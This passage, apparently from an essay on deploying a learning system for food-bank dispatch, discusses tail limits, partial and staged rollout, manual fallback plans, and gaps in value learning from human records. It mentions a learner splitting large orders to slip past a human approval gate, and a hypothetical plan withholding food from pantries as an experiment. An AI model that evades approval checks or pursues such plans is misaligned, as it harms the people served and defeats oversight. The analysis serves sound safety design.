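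A limit on the worst outcome, or tail limit, can restrict either its probability or its size. A probability limit might allow no more than one total failure in ten years, and the board would need about 30 years without a failure to confirm that with 95% confidence. A size limit is much easier to check. If every order above 2 tonnes needs the dispatcher's approval, the learner cannot send 30 tonnes to an empty warehouse in one order without that approval, however likely it was to try. This works only if the dispatcher reads the requests instead of approving them by habit, and if the software stops the learner from splitting a large order into fifteen small ones.

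Using the learner at only some sites also limits the size of a failure. If the shared model ran half of the 1,000 sites and dispatchers ran the rest, the average would rise from 5 errors a day to 7.5, but the worst days would have about 505 errors instead of 1,000. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a shared failure is than scattered ones. If relief crews could cover 500 sites but not 1,000, the mixed arrangement would probably be better.

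Staged use helps with a narrower set of problems, mainly faults that appear soon after an update. If every new version runs at 20 sites for two weeks before the others install it, a fault that appears immediately will affect 20 sites instead of 1,000. Staging does much less about faults that appear only in unusual conditions, because an outside event, such as a cyberattack or a sudden change in food prices, can trigger the same fault at every site long after the last stage.

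Switching the learner off helps only if something can take its place. When dispatchers fail independently, a relief crew that can cover 50 sites is almost always enough. When the learner fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 sites need cover on the same day, and most of a crew that large would have nothing to do on the other 199 days. The food banks could instead keep an emergency plan, such as an equal share for every pantry, that volunteers can carry out from a printed sheet. The plan would do worse than the learner on nearly every ordinary day, but it would not fail for the same reasons.

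### What a record of human error leaves out

A record of past human mistakes contains only mistakes that people had the chance and the inclination to make. The board could list every error in the dispatcher's files and require the learner to make fewer of each, but it would still know nothing about errors that aren't in the files. Crash statistics from human drivers would not have led anyone to test whether a self-driving car would drag someone while trying to park safely.

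The record also comes from a world people have arranged to guard against human weaknesses. Crates, for example, have large labels because tired people misread small ones. A machine may read small labels perfectly but misread a torn barcode. No safeguard covers torn barcodes because they never confused people. The machine's error can then do more harm than a human error of the same size because nobody was ready to catch it.

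The gaps may be wider with values. Nobody at the food bank has had to tell the dispatcher not to withhold food from thirty-nine pantries for a month to study how the fortieth responds. She would never consider it, so her records contain no decision against it, and no one has asked the staff to vote on it. A learner that infers values from records and votes therefore has no direct evidence that this plan is unacceptable. The board could show staff strange plans as well as plausible ones, and a second program could search for plans that score well but horrify people. Both would find some of these errors before any deliveries are made. Neither could establish that there are no others, and neither could a comparison with the dispatcher, because she has made no decisions about plans she never considered.
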